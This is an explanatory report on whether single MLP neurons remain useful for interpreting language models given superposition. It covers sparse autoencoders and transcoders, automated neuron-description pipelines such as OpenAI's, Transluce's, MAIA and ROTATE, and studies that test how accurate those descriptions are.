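# How useful single neurons remained for interpreting language models after superposition

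## Neurons, superposition and learned dictionaries

Large language models such as Llama, Gemma and Claude are neural networks that predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Interpretability researchers try to explain what these models do by studying the computation inside them. Single neurons were long the obvious place to look because they are small enough to watch, describe and switch off. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

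From about 2022, most researchers in the field came to see the neuron as the wrong unit for interpreting language models, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Many turned to learned dictionaries, which re-describe a model's internal activity using a much larger set of units called features. Some kept working with neurons, and since 2025 several groups have directly compared neurons with learned dictionaries. How much the case against neurons rules out depends on what a neuron computes.

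### What a neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer carries one long vector per token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. In each layer an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on every token separately. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the list, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of the list in the middle. In the original transformer its value is

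activation = σ(input weights · x + bias)

where σ is a function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Every neuron also has a vector of output weights. The layer multiplies each neuron's output weights by its activation, adds up the results, and writes the sum into the residual stream. So a neuron detects one direction in the stream and writes another.

Most recent models use a more complicated neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several gated versions of the layer, and one of them, SwiGLU, has become standard: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among its users. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, and

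activation = SiLU(gate weights · x) × (up weights · x)

SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. For large positive z it is close to z, for large negative z it is close to zero, and in between it dips to about −0.28. If a token's gate product is 3 and its up product is 2, SiLU(3) is about 2.9, so the activation is about 5.7. If the up product is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the gate product is −3, the activation is within 0.3 of zero for either up product.

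A gated neuron can therefore fire strongly in two opposite ways, adding its output weights to the residual stream in one context and subtracting them in another, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out. The two signs may be largely unrelated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B that goes negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Pooling the two signs makes such a neuron look mixed even where each side is fairly coherent. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts every gated neuron as two features, one per sign.

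Neuron activations are also easy to confuse with the MLP output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, but its MLP output has only 4,096 coordinates, each of which is a weighted sum over all the layer's neurons. Earlier comparisons of neurons with dictionaries often treated these output coordinates as neurons, and Arora and colleagues found that this choice accounts for much of why neurons performed poorly in circuits.

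Of the two sets of coordinates, only the activations form a privileged basis, meaning a set of coordinates that the architecture treats specially. One could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and have essentially the same model. This fails inside the MLP because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.4, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1), so the rotated layer computes a different function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron has a meaning. Such a basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they do.

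### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Single neurons often do not stand for single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one thing monosemantic. Barez and colleagues define polysemantic neurons more strictly than most, requiring that the neuron be strongly active for two distinct concepts and that interventions on it influence the model's behaviour on both. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that if each neuron stood for a simple concept, one could hope to read a network's algorithm off the connections between neurons, but polysemantic neurons prevent this.

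The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. (A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is Korean", that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations.) Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature was absent with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1. When five features were usually present and the network had only two dimensions, it represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were mostly absent, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, because a feature that is present also produces a weak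 signal for the features it overlaps with. But a nonlinearity can filter out weak signals, and features that are rarely present rarely occur together. Purely linear networks never stored extra features this way.

A layer of two neurons can show why superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. Suppose the layer represents three features: A activates the neurons in the pattern (1, 0), B in the pattern (0, 1) and C in the pattern (0.7, 0.7). At most one feature is present at a time, and its strength, from 0 to 1, scales the pattern. If neuron 1 has an activation of 0.5, either A is present at strength 0.5 or C is present at a strength of about 0.71. If its activation is 0, either B is present at some strength or no feature is present. Neuron 2 is ambiguous between B and C in the same way. Neither neuron alone can identify every feature, but the two together can, because only C activates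 both.

But C can never push neuron 1 past 0.7, so if neuron 1 is above 0.9, the feature must be A alone. A neuron can therefore represent a single feature at the top of its range and a mixture across the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this pattern when they compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B at their highest activations and across their full range. However, if strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 0.9 threshold catches only one in ten occurrences of A. This inference is also valid only if one feature is active at a time, since A at 0.5 and C at 0.6 together put neuron 1 at 0.92.

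Superposition implies that some neurons are mixed, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. It does not imply that all neurons are mixed. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with ten features and five hidden neurons, single-feature and mixed neurons appeared in the same network, and mixed neurons became more common as the features became rarer. They also thought single-feature neurons were rare in large language models, and were unsure how much of the toy results would carry over. A mixed neuron can still be useful, as the earlier example of neuron 1 above 0.9 shows.

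The reverse inference, from mixed neurons to superposition, also fails. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so training will favour it. Mixed neurons may also arise by accident. *Incidental polysemanticity* traces how features in a small autoencoder can end up on the same neuron during training. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that mixed neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature,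 and they consider superposition in large language models still a hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Bricken and colleagues had hoped to train models in which each neuron responded to a single feature. They even trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but some neurons still responded to several features. They concluded that this approach would not work for language models and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary models after training.

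Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. An encoder computes each feature's strength by applying a ReLU to a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. In the two-neuron layer, a dictionary with directions for A, B and C could rebuild the reading (0.5, 0.5) from A and B at 0.5 each, a total of 1, or from C alone at about 0.71, which has the lower penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Other researchers have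 since trained SAEs on MLP outputs and on the residual stream.

An SAE describes a vector at one place in the model but doesn't show how the MLP produced it. A transcoder is a wide, sparse MLP trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It has many more hidden units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active on any token. Because it covers the nonlinear step, a researcher can substitute it for the layer and trace how a feature in one layer feeds a feature in the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to the outputs of its own MLP layer and all later ones. Both kinds only approximate the MLPs they replace. Barez and colleagues note that when Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoder reconstructions, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

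Work concentrated on these methods in 2023 and 2024 largely because dictionary features scored higher than neurons in automated ratings of interpretability, the motive Shabalin and Piotrowski single out. It also helped that the methods scaled. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters, and ready-made dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 soon spared others from training their own. But according to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, which makes it hard to regard any one dictionary as the model's own vocabulary.

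The case against neurons is still the standard account, however. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues introduces features by explaining that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers should look for other units. One sentence in the survey covers recent findings that MLP activations may be fairly interpretable without being decomposed, including the circuits that Arora and colleagues traced through neurons.

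### Four questions about a neuron

"Neurons are the wrong unit" can mean several things, and the two-neuron layer shows how much these meanings differ. One meaning is that neurons lack short, accurate descriptions. Neuron 1 has such a description, "A, and more weakly C". A mixed neuron's description is longer, but it can be completely accurate.

A neuron is selective if its activation indicates one thing, which is a separate question from whether a description of the neuron is accurate. Neuron 1 is selective only when its activation is above 0.7. Bricken and colleagues combine the two questions in their criteria for a good decomposition, which ask for a description that holds whenever a feature is active. For neurons it is better to keep them separate, because a description based on the strongest activations may be wrong for all the others.

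Suppose a researcher thinks neuron 1 detects A and sets it to zero to remove A. This works when A is present. But when C is present at full strength, the pattern changes from (0.7, 0.7) to (0, 0.7), which is the pattern for B at a strength of 0.7, so the intervention has turned C into B. The researcher could have predicted this from a full description of the neuron, but not from the label "A". Barez and colleagues propose three checks for dictionary features that apply equally well to neurons: whether removing the unit removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else.

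The last question is whether a few neurons are enough to explain a behaviour, and the answer depends surprisingly little on the other three. Two neurons account for everything the toy layer can do, though neither is selective. Conversely, a model might have thousands of clean, well-described neurons, yet a behaviour could depend on so many of them that listing them would not explain it.

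## Automatic descriptions of every neuron in a model

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, far too many to describe by hand. Since 2023, researchers have used other language models to write the descriptions. There are also too many descriptions to check by hand, so models do most of the scoring too, and interpreting the scores takes some care.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

Automatic descriptions of neurons began in computer vision. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls the method of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI the seminal one for language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), they used GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

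*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how Bills and colleagues generated and scored explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They ran 50,000 texts through the model and kept, for each neuron, the 20 texts on which it fired most strongly. They gave GPT-4 the tokens of such texts with the neuron's activation beside each one, and asked for a short explanation. Then they gave a second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, the explanation and a text without activations, and had it predict the activation on every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the true activations.

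The scores were low, with a mean of 0.151 according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's announcement said that slightly more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about one in 300) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores also fell with depth in the network and with model size, which was unpromising for using the method on larger models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident explanations were often imprecise.

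Low scores can mean that the descriptions are bad or that neurons are hard to describe. One way Bills and colleagues improved the descriptions was to have GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, run these through GPT-2 XL, and let GPT-4 revise its explanation in light of the activations. They also tried explaining directions in the activations of layer 10 instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated the last two steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons.

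This result is weaker evidence against neurons than it looks, because the procedure kept changing the direction until it fitted its explanation, whereas a neuron's weights are fixed after training. It does show that layer 10 contains directions that are easy to describe, but not that GPT-2 XL uses them.

A correlation with activations also leaves out what the neuron does to the rest of the model. Bills and colleagues had a second score for this. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, and compared this with the change from replacing the activations by their average:

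ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

A score of 1 means replacing the real activations with the simulated ones doesn't change the output, and a score of 0 means the explanation is no more useful than a constant. This score takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

### What a simulation score measures

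Suppose a neuron responds to the names of countries, and two descriptions compete to explain its activations on one short sentence.

| | She | visited | South | Korea | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "names of countries" | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Predicted from "people and places" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between true activations a and predictions p:

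r = Σ(a − mean a)(p − mean p) / √( Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(p − mean p)² )

For "names of countries" this gives 84.8 / √(99.2 × 73.2), or about 0.995. For "people and places" it gives 18 / √(99.2 × 20), or about 0.40.

The second score is surprisingly high for a description that predicts the same activation for "visited" and "Korea". The whole score comes from the full stop, the only token with a different prediction. Without it, the prediction would be constant and the correlation undefined. So a description can score 0.4 by indicating only very roughly where the neuron is inactive.

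Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. A prediction of (0, 0, 4, 5, 0) would score a perfect 1, though every activation in it is half the true size. The score is also easy to misread, because the share of the variation in activations that a prediction accounts for is the square of the correlation. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%, 0.4 to 16%, and 0.15 to about 2%.

A description's score also depends on which texts are used to test it. Most neurons are inactive on most texts, so a purely random sample might contain hardly any activity to predict. Choi and colleagues scored each description on the 20 held-out texts with the strongest activations plus 5 random ones, a mixture they took from Bills and colleagues. The random texts are meant to lower the scores of descriptions that are too broad, but five will seldom include a text that is closely related to what activates the neuron and yet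 doesn't activate it. If a neuron fired only on "South Korea", the random texts would probably not mention any other country, and "names of countries" could score as well as the exact answer. Choi and colleagues concluded from early use of their descriptions that they needed a score that rewards precision in related contexts.

### Transluce's pipeline for Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an interpretability start-up, published descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model. They kept the overall plan of explaining, simulating and scoring, but changed nearly every step.

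They began with more text, combining 10 billion tokens of web pages with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. They included the conversations because a chat model may have neurons that only conversations activate. The text was cut into sequences of up to 95 tokens and divided into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing between them and one for testing the chosen descriptions.

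Llama's gated neurons can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so Choi and colleagues collected a set of texts from each extreme for every neuron and described the two sets separately. One neuron activates positively on mentions of the east coast and the eastern Sierra, and negatively on mentions of the Pacific Northwest, Puget Sound and Kent, Washington.

An explainer model, at first GPT-4o-mini, then read 10 to 20 of these texts and proposed a description. Bills and colleagues had put a number beside every token, which breaks up the text. Choi and colleagues kept the text intact and put double braces around the most active tokens, and the descriptions scored higher. They also gave the explainer one worked example. Adding more examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores. They guess that both changes made the explainer's proposals too similar.

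Variety mattered because the researchers sampled many descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-k sampling). For example, the explainer proposed five descriptions for the positive side of a neuron in Llama's last layer. Four of them mentioned technical terms, capital letters, official documentation or stability, and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The other listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" and scored 0.86. With only one attempt, this neuron would probably have looked inexplicable.

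With 25 proposals for each side of each neuron, the full run produced about 23 million descriptions to score. Prompting a large model to simulate activations would have been far too slow, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to read a description and a text and output a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. Ideally they would have trained this simulator on accurate descriptions, but they needed a simulator to identify them. So they trained a first version on randomly chosen proposals for about 2,000 neurons, used it to pick the best proposals for another 2,000, and trained the final version on those.

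The last step was distillation, which means training one model on the best outputs of another. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 proposed descriptions for each side of 2,000 neurons, so that it could write descriptions directly. The published database contains the best of 25 proposals from this distilled explainer. They later distilled the explainer again into an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which did slightly better. Its weights are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

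Generating the descriptions cost about $16,000 and simulating activations about $5,200, or only $0.046 per neuron for both signs together. The breakdown doesn't list the cost of running Llama over the corpus or of training the explainer and simulator. The cost should grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 1,333,248 MLP neurons in Gemma 3 27B. Describing them all at the same rate would cost about $61,000.

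### How good the descriptions are

Choi and colleagues compared their automatic descriptions with those of a human expert on 100 random neurons, using either the positive or the negative activations of each. Four people had tried the task, and the highest scorer, a co-author, described all 100. The expert saw the same kind of texts as the explainer and could revise each description after seeing its score. On held-out texts, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the expert's, and they scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

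Some of this advantage may come from the simulator, which had trained on automatic descriptions and could have adapted to their style. Choi and colleagues checked by rescoring all the descriptions with a larger Llama that they prompted but did not train, as Bills and colleagues did with GPT-4. The averages dropped to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, on 65 neurons, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.02, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁹ before).

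Another part of the advantage may come from the number of attempts, since the pipeline had 25 per neuron and the expert wrote three on average. I would not call the explainer more perceptive than a person based on these numbers, only at least as good when it gets many more tries. But the expert needed 3.6 minutes per description, and at that pace describing both signs of every neuron in Llama would take about 55,000 hours.

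More attempts do raise the score in a regular way. For GPT-4o-mini before distillation, the average score of the best of k descriptions followed a power law that levels off, which has the general form

score(k) = ceiling − b × k^(−c)

A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 attempts also predicted the results for 26 to 50. Gains shrink quickly as attempts increase. If c were 0.5, for instance, four attempts would halve the distance between the one-attempt score and the ceiling, and it would take 16 to halve it again. Distillation was more effective than adding attempts, since the distilled GPT-4o-mini needed 50 attempts to reach a score that would have taken the original about 150. The distilled model also had a higher ceiling, so at least part of what limited the original's score was the explainer itself, rather than how well words can describe the neurons.

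Scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, a different pattern from the one in GPT-2 XL. In layers 14 to 18 and in layers 30 and 31, the distribution had two peaks. One group of neurons had good descriptions and another had poor ones, so few neurons there scored near the average. This split resembles the one between single-feature and mixed neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, but the resemblance is only suggestive, because a neuron can also score badly when it tracks one thing that is hard to put into words or hard for the simulator to recognise.

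Scores rose from 0.15 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024, but this does not show that descriptions became four times better. The same descriptions of the same 100 neurons scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so much of the rise may come from a simulator trained for the task. Even 0.38 is not comparable with 0.15, because the neurons belong to a different model, the texts come from a different corpus, and the newer score is for the best of many descriptions, with positive and negative activations scored separately. Choi and colleagues also tried the 2023 prompt format on Llama's neurons, and it too scored above 0.151, so some of the gain does not come from their better prompt. Their comparisons within a single set-up, such as prompts with highlighting against prompts with numbers, or 50 attempts against 25, are much more reliable.

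### Why Transluce described neurons

The pipeline can describe any quantity that a model computes, including SAE features, but Choi and colleagues gave two reasons for staying with neurons. The first, practical reason was that they found good descriptions of neurons useful for understanding a model's behaviour, and neurons come with the model, while somebody has to train an SAE. Their interface, Monitor, used the descriptions to let people search for neurons by meaning and steer the model through those neurons.

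The second reason to look at neurons is superposition itself. In the interface, they saw neurons with biblical descriptions fire on texts unrelated to the Bible. If this happens because several concepts share a neuron, watching that neuron may reveal why the model makes certain mistakes. In the two-neuron layer of the previous section, someone reading the neurons can see that A and C overlap, but the overlap is harder to notice in a dictionary that lists them as separate features.

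The first reason seems solid to me, but it is only about cost. Choi and colleagues did not score neurons and SAE features side by side, so their work gives no evidence that neurons have clearer meanings. The second reason is a conjecture. A misfiring neuron might affect the output, or other neurons might cancel its contribution, and we can't tell which from a description of what activates it.

Their descriptions also come almost entirely from the strongest activations, but Choi and colleagues noticed that the neurons that mattered most for a particular output often activated less strongly.

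### An agent that runs experiments

Both pipelines write a description from a fixed set of texts and never choose other inputs to test it on. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that does, which consists of the vision-language model GPT-4V and a set of tools. MAIA works on image models, and the "neurons" it describes are often channels of convolutional networks, each of which applies one filter across a whole image, rather than the MLP units that the word means elsewhere in this report.

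To describe a neuron, MAIA usually starts with the 15 images that activate it most, then writes small Python programs to test hypotheses about what the neuron responds to. A neuron that fires on dogs in bow ties might respond to the dog, the bow tie, or only the two together. MAIA can generate an image of a child in a bow tie, edit the tie out of a picture of a dog, and measure the activation each time. These tests change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as far as the image tools allow, so they provide causal evidence that a list of top images can't.

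Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three image models. They compared its descriptions with those from human experts using the same tools and from MILAN, an older system that writes a caption from the images that activate a neuron most. For each neuron, GPT-4 turned every description into seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that should not. A new instance of GPT-4 then read one description at a time and picked, from all 42 prompts, the seven that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers generated the images and measured the neuron's activations.

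The shared pool can expose incomplete descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and to dogs, and one description mentions only trains. That description would look perfect in a test built from it alone. In the shared pool, another description may have contributed pictures of dogs, for which the first description wrongly predicts no activation. But the test can catch an omission only if a competing description includes what was left out. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three models and often about as well as the experts'.

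No one knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also made 85 artificial ones with known behaviour. Some respond to a single concept, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another is present. People who compared the descriptions with the neurons' known behaviour preferred MAIA's to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and to the experts' in 53%, which is close to a tie. The concepts had to be simple enough for an object detector to find, so the test gives little evidence about neurons with subtler behaviour.

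A further experiment tested whether MAIA's findings were useful. An image classifier had learned to recognise four breeds of dog partly by the background, and its accuracy was 73.1% on test images with the backgrounds switched. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons from the last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to one breed regardless of background. A new classifier that used only these 22 reached 83.7%. Choosing 22 neurons by a standard statistical criterion gave 75.7%, so the gain didn't come just from having fewer neurons. When GPT-4V labelled the neurons from precomputed images instead of running experiments, accuracy was 69.0%.

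Experiments are expensive, though. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) repeated MAIA with a cheaper model, 100 neurons cost about $65 in one image network and $116 in another. That is 14 to 25 times what Transluce paid per neuron, so a run over all of Llama's neurons would cost between $300,000 and $530,000. The first run yielded no description for roughly 10 of the 100 neurons in the first network and 20 in the second. MAIA also needs supervision, since it sometimes shows confirmation bias or draws conclusions from too few images. It makes more sense for examining a few neurons that already seem important.

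### Later descriptions and their uses

The explain-and-simulate approach has spread to other kinds of model. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it to separate neurons that respond to images, to text or to both, including one that fires on the first word of every sentence. Transluce's database for Llama also remains in use. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses it to see which neurons respond to moral questions. It has GPT-4o-mini shorten the descriptions, groups them by meaning, and counts the active neurons in each group. The study does not check the descriptions on moral questions. It treats them as a way of sorting activity, not as proof that any neuron does moral reasoning, which seems the right level of trust. Readers who prefer the raw evidence can use *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, an online catalogue of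 texts that strongly activate each neuron in the earlier Llama 3 8B.

Newer methods try to improve on the single short description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes several for each neuron. GPT-4o first proposes broad explanations, then splits them into separate conditions. A clustering step groups the conditions by meaning, and GPT-4o then rewrites one description per group up to five times, using the simulation scores of earlier versions. Liu and colleagues applied the method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, and in Llama 3.1 8B the final averages ranged from 0.39 in layer 10 to 0.52 in layer 20.

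NeuronScope also reports how many meanings a neuron has, about five in Llama 3.1 8B and a little over two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. I doubt that these counts measure polysemanticity, because a neuron can be given several descriptions without having unrelated meanings. One Llama neuron gets six, including one for the # sign that opens a comment in Python and another for the first character of a line that opens a comment. Transluce's method describes a different neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, among them Corvallis, Fort Collins, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. NeuronScope divides this neuron's description into the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Every city in Transluce's list, including Rolla, has a university, so "American college towns" would cover them all.

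Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, address the reliance on top activations by starting from the neuron's weights. A model has a matrix U that turns a vector in the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector w by U therefore shows which tokens it is aligned with. For a neuron with one clear meaning, a few related tokens tend to have extreme scores and the rest scores near zero. The statistic for such heavy tails is kurtosis. The method, called ROTATE, looks for a rotated version v of the weights that minimises

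−λ × log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cosine similarity of v and w

The first term favours directions with a few extreme tokens, and the second keeps v close to the real neuron. After each search, ROTATE masks the tokens it has found and searches again, so one neuron yields dozens of directions. The searches need no text, but a language model then describes each direction using texts that activate it. It merges these descriptions into one for positive activations and one for negative.

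Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE's descriptions with Transluce's on 150 random Llama neurons. A judge model read a text that activates the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. ROTATE's lead was largest on texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons. A description based on the strongest activations should be weakest on these texts. But the judge saw only texts on which the neuron fires, so the test doesn't penalize descriptions for wrongly mentioning other things. This favors a description that combines dozens of directions, because it has more chances to mention whatever is in the text. The result is good evidence that Transluce's descriptions leave things out, but weaker evidence that ROTATE's are more accurate overall.

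All these descriptions concern what makes a neuron fire. OpenAI had already pointed out in its 2023 announcement that they leave out what the neuron does when it fires. A neuron that fires on full stops might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences. *ADAG* (2026) has a language model write a second description, covering the neuron's effect on the output. That model is given prompts with possible next tokens, each scored from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it, and summarises what the promoted tokens have in common. For the full-stop neuron, high scores on capitalised words would support the capitalisation explanation.

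## Tests of whether neuron descriptions are accurate

Simulation scores mostly test a description on texts that strongly activate the neuron, the same kind of text that the explainer read before writing the description. A description can score well and still be wrong about how the neuron responds to other inputs, or about how it affects the model's output. Researchers already knew that descriptions could be wrong about other inputs before anyone had automatically described the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

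### One BERT neuron on four datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer that represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron, although these are not MLP neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on each one separately. They interpreted each neuron in the usual way, by reading the sentences with the highest activations.

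The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and reported historical events, and those from novels described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. A description based on only one of these datasets would have been clear but would not have fit the other two.

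Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions in the 768-dimensional space. A convincing pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore not evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own.

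Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's representation space. BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest out change with the dataset.

For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, and this held in all four datasets. Random orderings would produce this in fewer than one pair in ten million.

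Since the MLP has a privileged basis, its neurons might differ from random directions more than BERT's coordinates do. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely for neurons that promote one particular next token, because they should behave the same way in any context. Its top texts for each neuron also came from at least two parts of the Pile, a deliberately varied collection. The variety in Choi and colleagues' mixture of web pages and chatbot conversations helps too, but a varied corpus doesn't help if the texts at the very top all come from one source.

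### Precision and recall of GPT-4's explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran the most thorough test of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, so the test covers only explanations that looked excellent. They interpreted each explanation strictly, to mean that the neuron has a positive activation on every word or phrase that fits the explanation and on nothing else.

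This claim fails if a phrase fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron, or if a phrase activates the neuron but doesn't fit the explanation. To test for the first failure, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test for the second, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit. By their own check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

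On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the explanation (recall). One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, explained as four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

Counting every activation above zero as firing probably lowers recall, because an explanation of a neuron's strong activations need not cover its weak ones. The same rule makes high precision easier to reach, since even a faint response counts as a success. The 64% precision is therefore the more serious result, because more than a third of the phrases that fitted an explanation produced no positive activation.

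Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score was no guide to accuracy. Its correlation with F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was −0.1. All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation, so this doesn't show that a score of 0.8 is no better than a score of 0.2. Huang and colleagues also put a number on how seldom five random texts expose a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the random texts exposes the error is

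1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

Some of the problem is that English descriptions can be vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". The explanation "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of the test, so vagueness should not account for most of the errors they counted. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might suit explanations better.

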